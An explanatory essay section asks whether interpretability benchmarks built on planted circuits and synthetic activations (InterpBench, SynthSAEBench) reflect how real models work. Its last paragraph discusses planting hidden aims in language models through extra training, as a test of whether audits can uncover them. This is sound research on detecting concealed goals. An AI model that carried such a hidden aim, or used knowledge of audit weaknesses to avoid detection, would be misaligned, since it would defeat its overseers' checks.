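### Do planted mechanisms resemble learned ones?

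A test on a planted mechanism is relevant only if ordinary models work in a similar way. InterpBench's networks have realistic weights, but each performs just one task, whereas a large language model uses the same components for many. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the networks have too few features to show how features overlap.

The third step of the training method also penalises any effect from components outside the chosen circuit, so the finished network shouldn't contain a second path that can do the same job. Such backup paths make real circuits hard to identify. An interpretability method can therefore succeed on every InterpBench network without being tested on the ambiguity in the two-path network. A fuller benchmark would include networks with deliberate backup paths and give credit for reporting both the main path and the backup.

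Artificial activations involve similar choices. SynthSAEBench represents every feature as a single direction, but some features of real models, such as the time of day, may lie on a circle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may also have properties that nobody has thought to include. They regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an autoencoder that fails on data that fit its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model.

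This is a good reason to take failures more seriously than successes, but artificial data isn't easier in every respect. Korznikov and colleagues packed 32 independent features into each dimension, and real features may be less crowded or have patterns that help an autoencoder find them. Success on artificial data also doesn't always carry over to real models. TopK did far better than the other types on their artificial data, but on Gemma its restricted versions were competitive with the trained one, as they were for the other types.

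Planted aims in language models are a more realistic test, because the rest of the model developed in the normal way. But an aim added by a few rounds of extra training may be stored differently from one that arose gradually, and the training may leave traces that make the aim easier to find. Researchers could measure how much this matters by planting the same aim in several ways, such as through written descriptions, examples of the behaviour or rewards, and comparing how often an investigation finds it. If the investigation worked for only one of these, that would be weak evidence that it could find an aim nobody had planted.
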